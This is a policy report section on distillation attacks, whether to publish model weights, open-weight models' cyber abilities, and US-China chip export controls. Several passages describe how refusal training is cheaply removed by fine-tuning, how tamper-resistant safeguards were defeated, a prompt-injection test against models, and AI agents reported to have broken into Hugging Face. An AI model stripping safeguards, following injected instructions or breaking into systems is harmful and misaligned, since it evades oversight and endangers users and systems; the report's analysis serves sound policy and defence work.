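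Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that such measures have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the company measured this itself, without an independent audit, and that distillers may have moved to other providers. Zhipu had already done so on a smaller scale when it gave up on copying Fable's cyber abilities and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, which it judged to have weaker safeguards.

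Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%, which can still affect many people. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, 1 million of them from distillers, and its filter catches 95% of the distillers' requests. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would block 950,000 requests from distillers and 99,000 from honest customers, so about 9% of the blocks would be mistakes. If distillers cut back to 50,000 requests a day, about two-thirds of the blocks would be mistakes.

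Honest customers whose work resembles distillation are probably most at risk, such as researchers who run the same test thousands of times or companies with one narrow product. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. This makes repeated probing expensive, but customers may also be charged for requests the filter blocks by mistake.

### Proposed penalties

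The House Select Committee on the CCP wants Congress to treat "adversarial distillation" as a controlled transfer of technology. Its definition would cover anyone who extracts a model's abilities by evading access controls, using fraudulent credentials or breaking terms that forbid training a competing model. Read literally, the last criterion would include an American start-up that openly pays for Claude and fine-tunes a small competing model on Claude's answers.

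The committee also wants BIS to consider putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) supports similar sanctions and a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, arguing that they would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the government had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October.

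Adding these companies to the Entity List would make it harder for them to buy American chips, but it would not stop them from opening false accounts. Anthropic's accusations against Zhipu concern June and July 2026, more than a year after Zhipu was put on the list in January 2025. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November two House committee chairmen suggested reducing demand for Chinese models instead, by banning them from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure.

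The AI Cyber Defense Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in October, is milder. It would give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to work with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them (The Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, 2026). One sponsor told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American developers and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). The standards would carry no penalties, but a shared definition would make the developers' figures easier to compare.

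## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

### What publication changes

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the controls it would have over a closed model, such as refusing requests, monitoring use and closing accounts. It also can't withdraw the model, because people will have copied the file to their own machines and to other websites. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

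Altering a published model is cheap. At the rates used earlier, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens costs about $100 in chip time, and teaching a model to stop refusing requests usually takes much less data.

The user still needs enough chips to run the model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to TechInformed. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, so running the model requires three servers with eight H200 chips each. Renting the servers at $2 per chip-hour costs $48 an hour, which many individuals could afford for an afternoon.

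Moonshot's licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but places few restrictions on internal use. A licence like this gives the developer a legal claim against a known company, but has little effect on a criminal who runs the model in private.

### Testing, comparing and weighing

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should test the model as an attacker would use it, with the safeguards removed, because a test of the finished product mostly measures how often it refuses. OpenAI went further before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible by training it on biological tasks with web browsing, and on hacking exercises in which it had to break into practice systems.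 The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields.

The next step is to compare the model with models that attackers can already use freely. A closed model of equal ability is a poor substitute for an open one if its developer blocks dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss would increase the biological capability available from open-weight models slightly at most, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

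If developers compare each new model only with the last one published, the danger can grow without limit through a series of small steps. Ten releases, each 5% more capable than the one before, increase capability by 63% in total. A developer can avoid this by also setting a fixed level of capability above which it will not publish.

The developer then weighs the harm that the model would add against its benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model would be worth $50 million a month to its users but would add a 1% chance of a $10 billion cyberattack in the first month, an expected harm of $100 million. If selected defenders already have the model and their repairs halve the risk each month, waiting one month avoids $100 million of expected harm and gives up $50 million of benefit. Waiting a second month avoids only $50 million of expected harm, which equals the benefit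 given up, so the developer should publish after a month or two.

If nobody can repair the weakness, as may be true of some biological threats, the expected harm stays at $100 million a month however long the developer waits, so it should withhold the weights. If a similar model is already available to download, the added harm is close to zero and the developer has little reason to wait.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected security partners access first. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws each month, as in the earlier example of staged access, they would fix about 27% of them in two weeks. Zhipu acknowledged that once it released the weights, it would have no control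 over how people used or modified the model.

### How far open-weight models trail

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better.

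The scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They used a generous test, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they required its central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released in April 2026, but Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

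In July 2026, AISI measured the lag on cyber tasks, mainly with two Chinese models. It first gave them 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

AISI also let the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Fully breaking into it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. AISI's overall figure of four to seven months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on this harder test. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

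Later estimates cover newer models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber tasks.

| What was measured | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | The best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
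| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days | Raschka |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

These numbers depend on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day until 3 December because no better open-weight model appeared.

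### Why a benchmark lag can mislead

The real gap in general ability between open-weight and closed models is probably larger than Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Edwards and Emberson point out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Companies that build closed models also hold back some of their best ones, and an index can't include a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

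On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, though a determined attacker would. It also found them much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with V4-Pro.

An average lag also hides large differences between skills. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that in June 2026, the month GLM-5.2 was released, it came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model at finding certain software flaws. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* described a trial by the company A Security in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in test applications, more than any of the five closed models tested. The trial used A Security's own attack software and included no Anthropic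 models.

Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it or carrying out a whole attack. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

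### How long a restricted capability stays restricted

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its restricted model, on 7 April 2026. The model later completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack, in 6 out of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Kimi K3, whose weights were due out by 27 July, completed it in 1 out of 10. The ability to complete the attack at all therefore stayed restricted for about 111 days.

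The same reliability takes longer to spread. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90), whereas an attacker with a 60% chance per attempt needs only three. The simulated network has no defenders, so failed attempts use only computing time, but on a defended network 21 failures would probably raise an alarm.

GLM-5.3's weights came out around 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos announcement. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3 reached Mythos' level. But Barry's figure, a lag of six to seven months, would put it level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos.

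If defenders again fixed half of the remaining flaws each month, about 80 out of 1,000 would be left after 111 days and 38 after 143.

Lambert, who supports open models, wrote in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos' weights had come out in April. A wave of serious software flaws then came to light in October. He still largely holds this view but says he is nervous about it.

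Lee (2026) gives one reason for concern in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 per release. Lambert notes that an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website. Even so, software makers who publish their fixes openly may need to deliver updates much faster.

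### Protections built into the weights

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. AISI says that people with the weights can often undo this training easily, and that it rarely needed to do so in its own tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One approach simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that later fine-tuning does not restore the dangerous ability. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their version withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attack could defeat such methods,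 so a safeguard that passes its designers' tests may still be weak.

Removing dangerous material from the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, leaving out text that could help with biological threats. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with earlier protections. Filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities.

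By the earlier rule of thumb, fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes one H100 less than nine hours and costs about $17. The protection therefore depends much more on how hard it is to collect the right text than on the price of computing power. That difficulty might stop an individual, but a state laboratory could have its own data. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone includes it in a prompt or lets the model search for it.

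Filtering training data is a better way to limit a model's biological capabilities than its hacking capabilities. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a good general assistant, but a model that writes software well has already learned much of what it needs to find flaws in software.

Weak safeguards can also harm honest users of an open-weight model. The safety company Gray Swan tested whether attackers could take control of models by hiding instructions in documents the models were given. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia and 2.3% of the time against the best closed model. A company that downloads a model has to add its own protection against such attacks.

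### Tracing a downloaded model

A developer can sign a model so that anyone who downloads it can check that the files are genuine. The developer's software calculates a hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if even one weight in the file changes, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The user recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation released the first full version of a tool for this in April 2025.

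A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the model is safe or that the developer described its training honestly. Someone who fine-tunes the model for crime can publish the result unsigned.

A good record would also list the training data, the parent model and every later round of fine-tuning. On Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, uploaders can name the parent model on the model's page, but the site relies largely on them to be honest.

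Statistical tests can identify the model that another was built from, even when the uploader has not named it. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave pairs of models the same prompts and measured how often they produced the same next token. If two models agree much more than unrelated models do, one probably descends from the other. Among more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the descendants, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were descendants. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, one seven-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

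If an investigator has both models' weights, comparing them directly can be more accurate. Training starts from random values, so models trained separately have unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned copy keeps traces of its parent's. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. But investigators can't use this method on a model that its owner offers only over the internet, and it would miss a distilled model trained from its own random starting values.

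Even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms when descendants are rare. Suppose a hosting site checks 10,000 uploads, of which 100 descend from a dangerous model, with a test that catches 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The test would flag 85 descendants and 198 unrelated models, so staff would have to examine each flagged model before removing anything.

Once a file has spread, tracing can still show which model it came from, whose licence applies and which known weaknesses it may have inherited, but it can't identify who holds copies or delete those copies.

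### Hosting sites

Hosting sites are among the few places where anyone can still limit access to a published model. Hugging Face lets developers approve users before they download a model, and it can also remove models. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had fine-tuned on abusive posts from an internet forum, but people who had already downloaded it kept their copies. Removal makes a model harder for casual users to find, but a determined user can turn to file-sharing networks or another host, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

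In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face. The leading seller of AI chips would also control a major distributor of open-weight models, so the US government could approach one company about both chips and models. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the site open, because people who download models need chips to run them. Rival chipmakers may worry that the site will favour models designed for Nvidia's chips, and some Chinese developers may prefer a host in China.

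### The case for openness

Independent researchers need weights to study how a model works inside, and AISI says some of its own safety research depends on them. With a closed model, researchers can study only what the developer lets them see, and the developer can change or withdraw the model before anyone has repeated an experiment.

Openness can also help defenders. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards kept leading American models from helping with the investigation. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. A filter often can't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, but a defender who holds the weights doesn't have to get past it. Zhipu, GLM-5.2's developer, says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet. Outsiders would have to check how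 many are serious.

Open-weight models also create competition, because any company can host the same model and charge less than the others. Buyers can keep private data on their own machines and continue to use a model after its developer stops supporting it. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's strategy of relying on leading closed models may be losing ground to these cheaper alternatives.

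Low prices matter most in poorer countries. A full run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A university or hospital could make similar savings on ordinary work, adapt V4-Pro to a local language, and keep using it if a foreign company or government cut off access. Access can end without warning, as it did when Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide after a US order in June 2026.

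These arguments are persuasive for the great majority of models, which give attackers little they don't already have. They are weaker for a model that is well ahead of its open-weight rivals in a dangerous skill. A hospital or a translator doesn't need a model that can break into networks, and waiting a few months would do them little harm compared with a mistaken release that nobody can reverse. Defenders do need such a model, but developers can give it to them first through staged access.

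### US and Chinese policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish open models. The export control on closed weights, which BIS removed in November 2026, had exempted published weights. CAISI tests leading open-weight models and publishes the results, but has no power to stop a release. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, though less capable than the leading American models.

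There are signs that US policy could become stricter. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such strong cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Axios wrote in August 2026 that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. In November, the House chairmen proposed keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, which would leave everyone outside the federal government free to download them.

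The Chinese government has encouraged open-source AI, including in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. Its rules for AI services offered to the Chinese public deal largely with content and registration. Zhipu presented its two-week delay as its own decision.

An American limit on publishing weights would apply to American developers such as Amazon but not to Chinese ones such as Moonshot and Zhipu. It would therefore do little to reduce what attackers could download, because by Raschka's measure the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one in December 2026.

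## Judging whether the controls slow the spread

A supply control works if it delays an actor from gaining a capability or limits the actor to a weaker version of it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the control, so judging whether it worked requires a guess, which differs by actor and capability. For example, US chip rules may delay Alibaba's next frontier model by months but make no difference to a fraud ring that downloads an older model.

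### Why neither a strong model nor a lag is proof

The Chinese company Moonshot might have released a better model than Kimi K3, or released K3 sooner, if it could have bought Nvidia's best chips freely. So the controls may have slowed Chinese developers, even though opponents often cite strong Chinese models such as K3 as evidence that the controls have failed.

Supporters of the controls cite China's lag in AI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Chinese developers might have trailed even without the controls, because they also have less money. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Kyle Chan attributes their shortage of computing power to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years,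 while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

A rough formula shows how much the verdict depends on the guess. Suppose the leader trains with *R* times as much computation as the follower. Suppose also that effective computation, meaning the amount of arithmetic multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, grows by a factor of *G* a year for both. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after *L* years:

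L = ln R / ln G

The computation used for the largest models grows about 5× a year. Multiplying that by 3×, the lowest of the main estimates of yearly algorithmic progress, gives a *G* of about 15. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian-language report from ServerNews, says the Institute for Progress (IFP) puts *R* at about 16. These values give a lag of 12 months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that IFP's own analysis found a lag of about 13 months.

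The controls are responsible only for the part of the lag that would disappear without them:

| *R* if there had been no controls | Lag without controls | Part of the 12 months due to controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 9 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 8 | 9 months | 3 months |

Projected spending points to the last row of the table. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest US data-centre owners would spend about $764 billion in 2026, 7.5 times the roughly $102 billion projected for China's four major ones. But Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips. If so, the controls also caused part of the spending gap. Three months is therefore nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the middle.

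The actual lag is about half what the formula predicts. Heffernan reports that IFP attributes the difference to distillation, while ServerNews more cautiously calls distillation one of the key factors. Published research, smuggled chips and benchmarks that overstate Chinese models' abilities could also explain some of the difference, and nobody has measured how much each factor contributes.

### The best model, the number of users and the first date of access

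A shortage of chips can lower the quality of the best model a developer trains, reduce the number of people the developer can serve, or delay when a given actor first gains a capability. Controls may have a large effect on one of these and almost none on another.

Tencent's executives described such a split between training models and running them in November 2026, days after the US restricted rentals. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected the next version of its Hunyuan model to take longer to train. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, saw no effect on the cloud business, which mainly runs finished models and could do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

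Mitchell's claim is plausible for light use. Serving all 1.4 billion people in China would take about 84,000 H100s at the earlier rate of 6,000 for every 100 million people who each use 10,000 tokens a day. But if 100 million people each had a software agent that wrote code all day and generated a million tokens a day, they would need about 600,000 H100s. A shortage would therefore limit heavy use long before it limited ordinary chatbots.

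Limiting China's own chips does not cap the number of people who can use its open-weight models, because those models can also run on chips in other countries. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American-equipped data centres abroad strengthen the US position in chips and cloud services but also give Chinese models a platform.

An actor can first gain access to a model as soon as somebody publishes it for download, without waiting for enough chips to train its own.

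### Computing power in 2026

| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Held by the five largest US owners, end of 2025 | About 14 million | Epoch AI |
| Owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025, without smuggled or rented chips | About 1 million | Epoch AI |
| Available to China in autumn 2026, with smuggled and rented chips | 4.6 million | IFP, relayed by ServerNews |
| Forecast for China in 2027, made before the November rule | 8.8 million | IFP, relayed by ServerNews |
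| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI |

These figures cover different things. For instance, ServerNews describes the sixteenfold American advantage as one in computing power for training, which makes more sense than a ratio of national totals. It can hardly be the latter, because sixteen times 4.6 million is 74 million, and the world's total at the end of 2025 plus everything Nvidia expected to make in 2026 comes to about 43 million.

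Estimates of China's total computing power have some support from a second method. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst counted chips and estimated about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, while a colleague added up the workloads that Chinese companies run and estimated 2.8 million. They had not shared their results beforehand, but the second analyst admits that both could be wrong by similar amounts. Their figures are older than IFP's, which may explain much of the difference between the two sources.

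Rented computing power is the least certain part of China's supply. ChinaTalk estimates that it makes up about a fifth of the total, IFP nearly a quarter, and the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research roughly 30%. Cloud providers do not publish what they rent to Chinese companies, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

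### The case for denial

Supporters of denying China advanced chips argue that computing power limits every stage of AI work. David Feith writes in a piece published by the Hudson Institute that frontier AI "increasingly rewards scale" because a developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. On this view, selling good chips to China would remove its main handicap. The Institute for Progress argued that H200s would let Chinese developers build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones, at roughly 50% higher cost.

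Supporters also expect China's own chip production to stay far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that Huawei would supply 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. For 2025 it assumed 800,000 Huawei chips, double the highest public estimates, and called that assumption very aggressive. US officials had expected no more than about 200,000. Epoch AI later put the actual number at 800,000.

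That looks like a serious mistake about China's capacity, but many of those chips contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei has only Chinese memory to use, Epoch AI expects its output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The high number for 2025 is better evidence that foreign parts got through than that Chinese factories had caught up.

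How to judge chip sales depends partly on how much Huawei produces. The Institute for Progress (2026) calculated that the million chips the H200 rule could allow would be worth about four times what China could make that year. By Epoch AI's later estimate, they would be worth only slightly more than one year of Huawei's production.

The other half of the case is that a lead allows time for safety work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American developers can slow down for safety only as far as their lead over China allows, so democracies should keep the lead "as large as possible". A delay also gives software makers and governments more time to repair weaknesses before a rival can exploit them.

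Controls can create time for safety work, but that time may never be used. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the US always wants a larger lead, it will never use the one it has for safety work. Someone has to commit to using the time, for example by agreeing beforehand what a developer will test or defenders will fix before the next release.

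### How much time the rental rule might buy

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the November 2026 rule, if BIS enforces it, will add about six months to the American lead. The article measures this lead in computing power, not capability.

IFP had expected China's computing power to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in little more than a year, a doubling about every 15 months. At that rate, losing a fifth of the supply would set China's computing power back about five months, and losing a third about nine. ChinaTalk's figure of six months falls between the two. But the formula for the lag gives a much shorter delay in capability, between one and two months, because better methods and larger training budgets both help the follower catch up.

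The true effect is probably larger than that for some companies. The formula treats every chip as equally useful, but a developer that loses its only cluster suitable for the most advanced training can't replace it with scattered older chips. Developers abroad rent large clusters of Nvidia's newest chips, and ChinaTalk estimates that these clusters supply about a third of the computing power China can use for such training.

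The controls threaten smaller Chinese developers most. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and will get first choice of Chinese ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu have no other profitable business and must keep releasing models to raise money.

Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that it would affect the next year's products and that growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30% and 45%, from 53% in the latest quarter. He also said it was too early to know the effect on the company's Qwen models. These statements are good evidence that the companies expect a delay, since executives rarely volunteer bad news to investors. But they don't measure any actual delay, and a company can blame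 a US rule for delays with other causes.

Companies that build applications on existing models have noticed little effect from the controls. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told the news agency AFP that few such companies train their own models and that those that do don't need very powerful chips (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times).

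### The case for selling

Huang argues that selling American chips to Chinese customers will keep them dependent on American technology, while a ban forces Chinese chipmakers to improve. He has also complained that US companies are losing a $50 billion market, according to The Korea Times. Supporters of this view add that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead.

The revenue argument is weak while chips are scarce. In one quarter, Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2% of its revenue. At that scale, a $50 billion market would be worth roughly a tenth of its annual sales. But Nvidia's total revenue would rise by less than $50 billion, because as long as the memory shortage lasts, many chips sold to China would be chips it could not sell elsewhere. The argument would be stronger if supply caught up with demand.

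Huawei's sales also support the claim that bans build up rivals. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan) cites figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000. Huawei's leadership claims that its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), but this claim rests on Huawei's own data.

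IDC counts chips, not computing power, and does not say which Nvidia products it included. TrendForce (2026) forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 90% of China's high-end chip market in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the 34% share IDC gives Nvidia, unless the two firms define the market differently.

A protected home market has not yet made Huawei a strong rival worldwide. Its best chip has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, and Epoch AI expects its chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei is selling many more chips but falling further behind in the computing power it can supply. Continued sales could pay for later improvements, so this evidence is stronger for the next few years than for the 2030s.

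### Whether self-reliance came first

China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls. Its plans date from 2015 and 2017, and the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019.

The controls have probably sped up the development of China's own chip industry. The broker Everbright Securities estimates that Huawei's share of the Chinese market roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, Hindustan Times reports. Lau expects the latest rule to "speed up" the Chinese chip industry, and Wu says that Alibaba's own chip development is ahead of the company's original expectations. Huawei has brought forward its Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models, by three quarters to early 2027. According to Epoch AI's account of Huawei's plans, the 960 generation should roughly match the H200's arithmetic performance. IFP had expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the end of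 2027.

Beijing limits even the Nvidia imports that US rules allow, so the size of this effect is hard to judge. Repealing the US controls would not restore the market Nvidia had before 2022, because the Chinese government would still decide how much its companies could depend on Nvidia.

If Beijing admits only as many foreign chips as it needs while its own industry grows, sales relieve China's shortage without creating lasting dependence. This is a serious problem for the argument for selling. The argument made more sense in 2022, when Chinese companies could still choose Nvidia freely and had little reason to pay to switch.

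### The satellite rules of 1998

Opponents of the three chip bills in Congress warn against repeating a mistake made with satellites. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles and fighter jets. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the change, writes in Townhall that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US rules. Congress took nearly 15 years to reverse the policy. By then, the Defense and State Departments had concluded that it was harming American industry and security.

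The comparison with the satellite rules fits some chip controls better than others. Those rules put American makers at a disadvantage with customers well beyond China, who could buy elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similarly wide reach. Controls aimed at China affect fewer customers, who can't yet find equal substitutes in large numbers. The Dutch government also supports the restrictions on toolmakers, whereas foreign satellite makers competed for the business that American companies lost.

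Tiahrt's more useful point is that laws are hard to change. BIS can amend its own rule in weeks, but a control that Congress writes into the defence bill stays until Congress acts again. His account doesn't consider whether China's rockets would have improved faster without the restrictions, which may still have achieved their security aim even if they damaged the industry.

### Selling to everyone else

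US policy tries to deny AI technology to rivals while selling it to other countries. The AI Action Plan of 2025, as quoted in John Lee's *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, called for building an "enduring global alliance" on American technology while preventing adversaries from "free-riding". The American AI Exports Program promotes complete packages of chips, models, software and infrastructure to allies and partners. The Center for a New American Security (2025) had similarly argued for spreading American computing power abroad to crowd out Chinese influence.

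The programme tests whether countries that can buy freely will choose the American package. Because it serves other customers, it doesn't show whether to sell to China. Bresnick's observation suggests that these countries may take only part of the package, by buying American chips and running Chinese models on them.

Lee argues that Southeast Asian governments may find Chinese offers hard to resist even where American technology is more advanced, and that warning them about dependence on China won't be enough. Strict controls can also push them towards Chinese suppliers. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in the region after the November rule, and that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. Malaysia lost business in that case, even though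 the customer was Chinese.

Other governments complain more about how often the controls change than about the controls themselves. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a stable US position to plan. It advises middle powers to diversify and to avoid relying for their security on AI systems they do not control. That advice applies to Chinese and American suppliers alike.

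### Whether efficiency makes hardware controls irrelevant

Chatham House also offers a third view, that AI has outgrown controls based on hardware. Developers can now improve models through better algorithms, model designs and ways of running them, and small models are often good enough for specific jobs. Chatham House concedes that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a very capable model at a much lower price than its American competitors.

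DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the controls than it appears. The company trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips designed to comply with the 2022 rule, so it succeeded partly because the first controls were loose. Efficient developers can also still benefit from more chips. If a new method halves the computation each experiment needs, a developer that also doubles its chips can run four times as many experiments. American developers can adopt published methods too.

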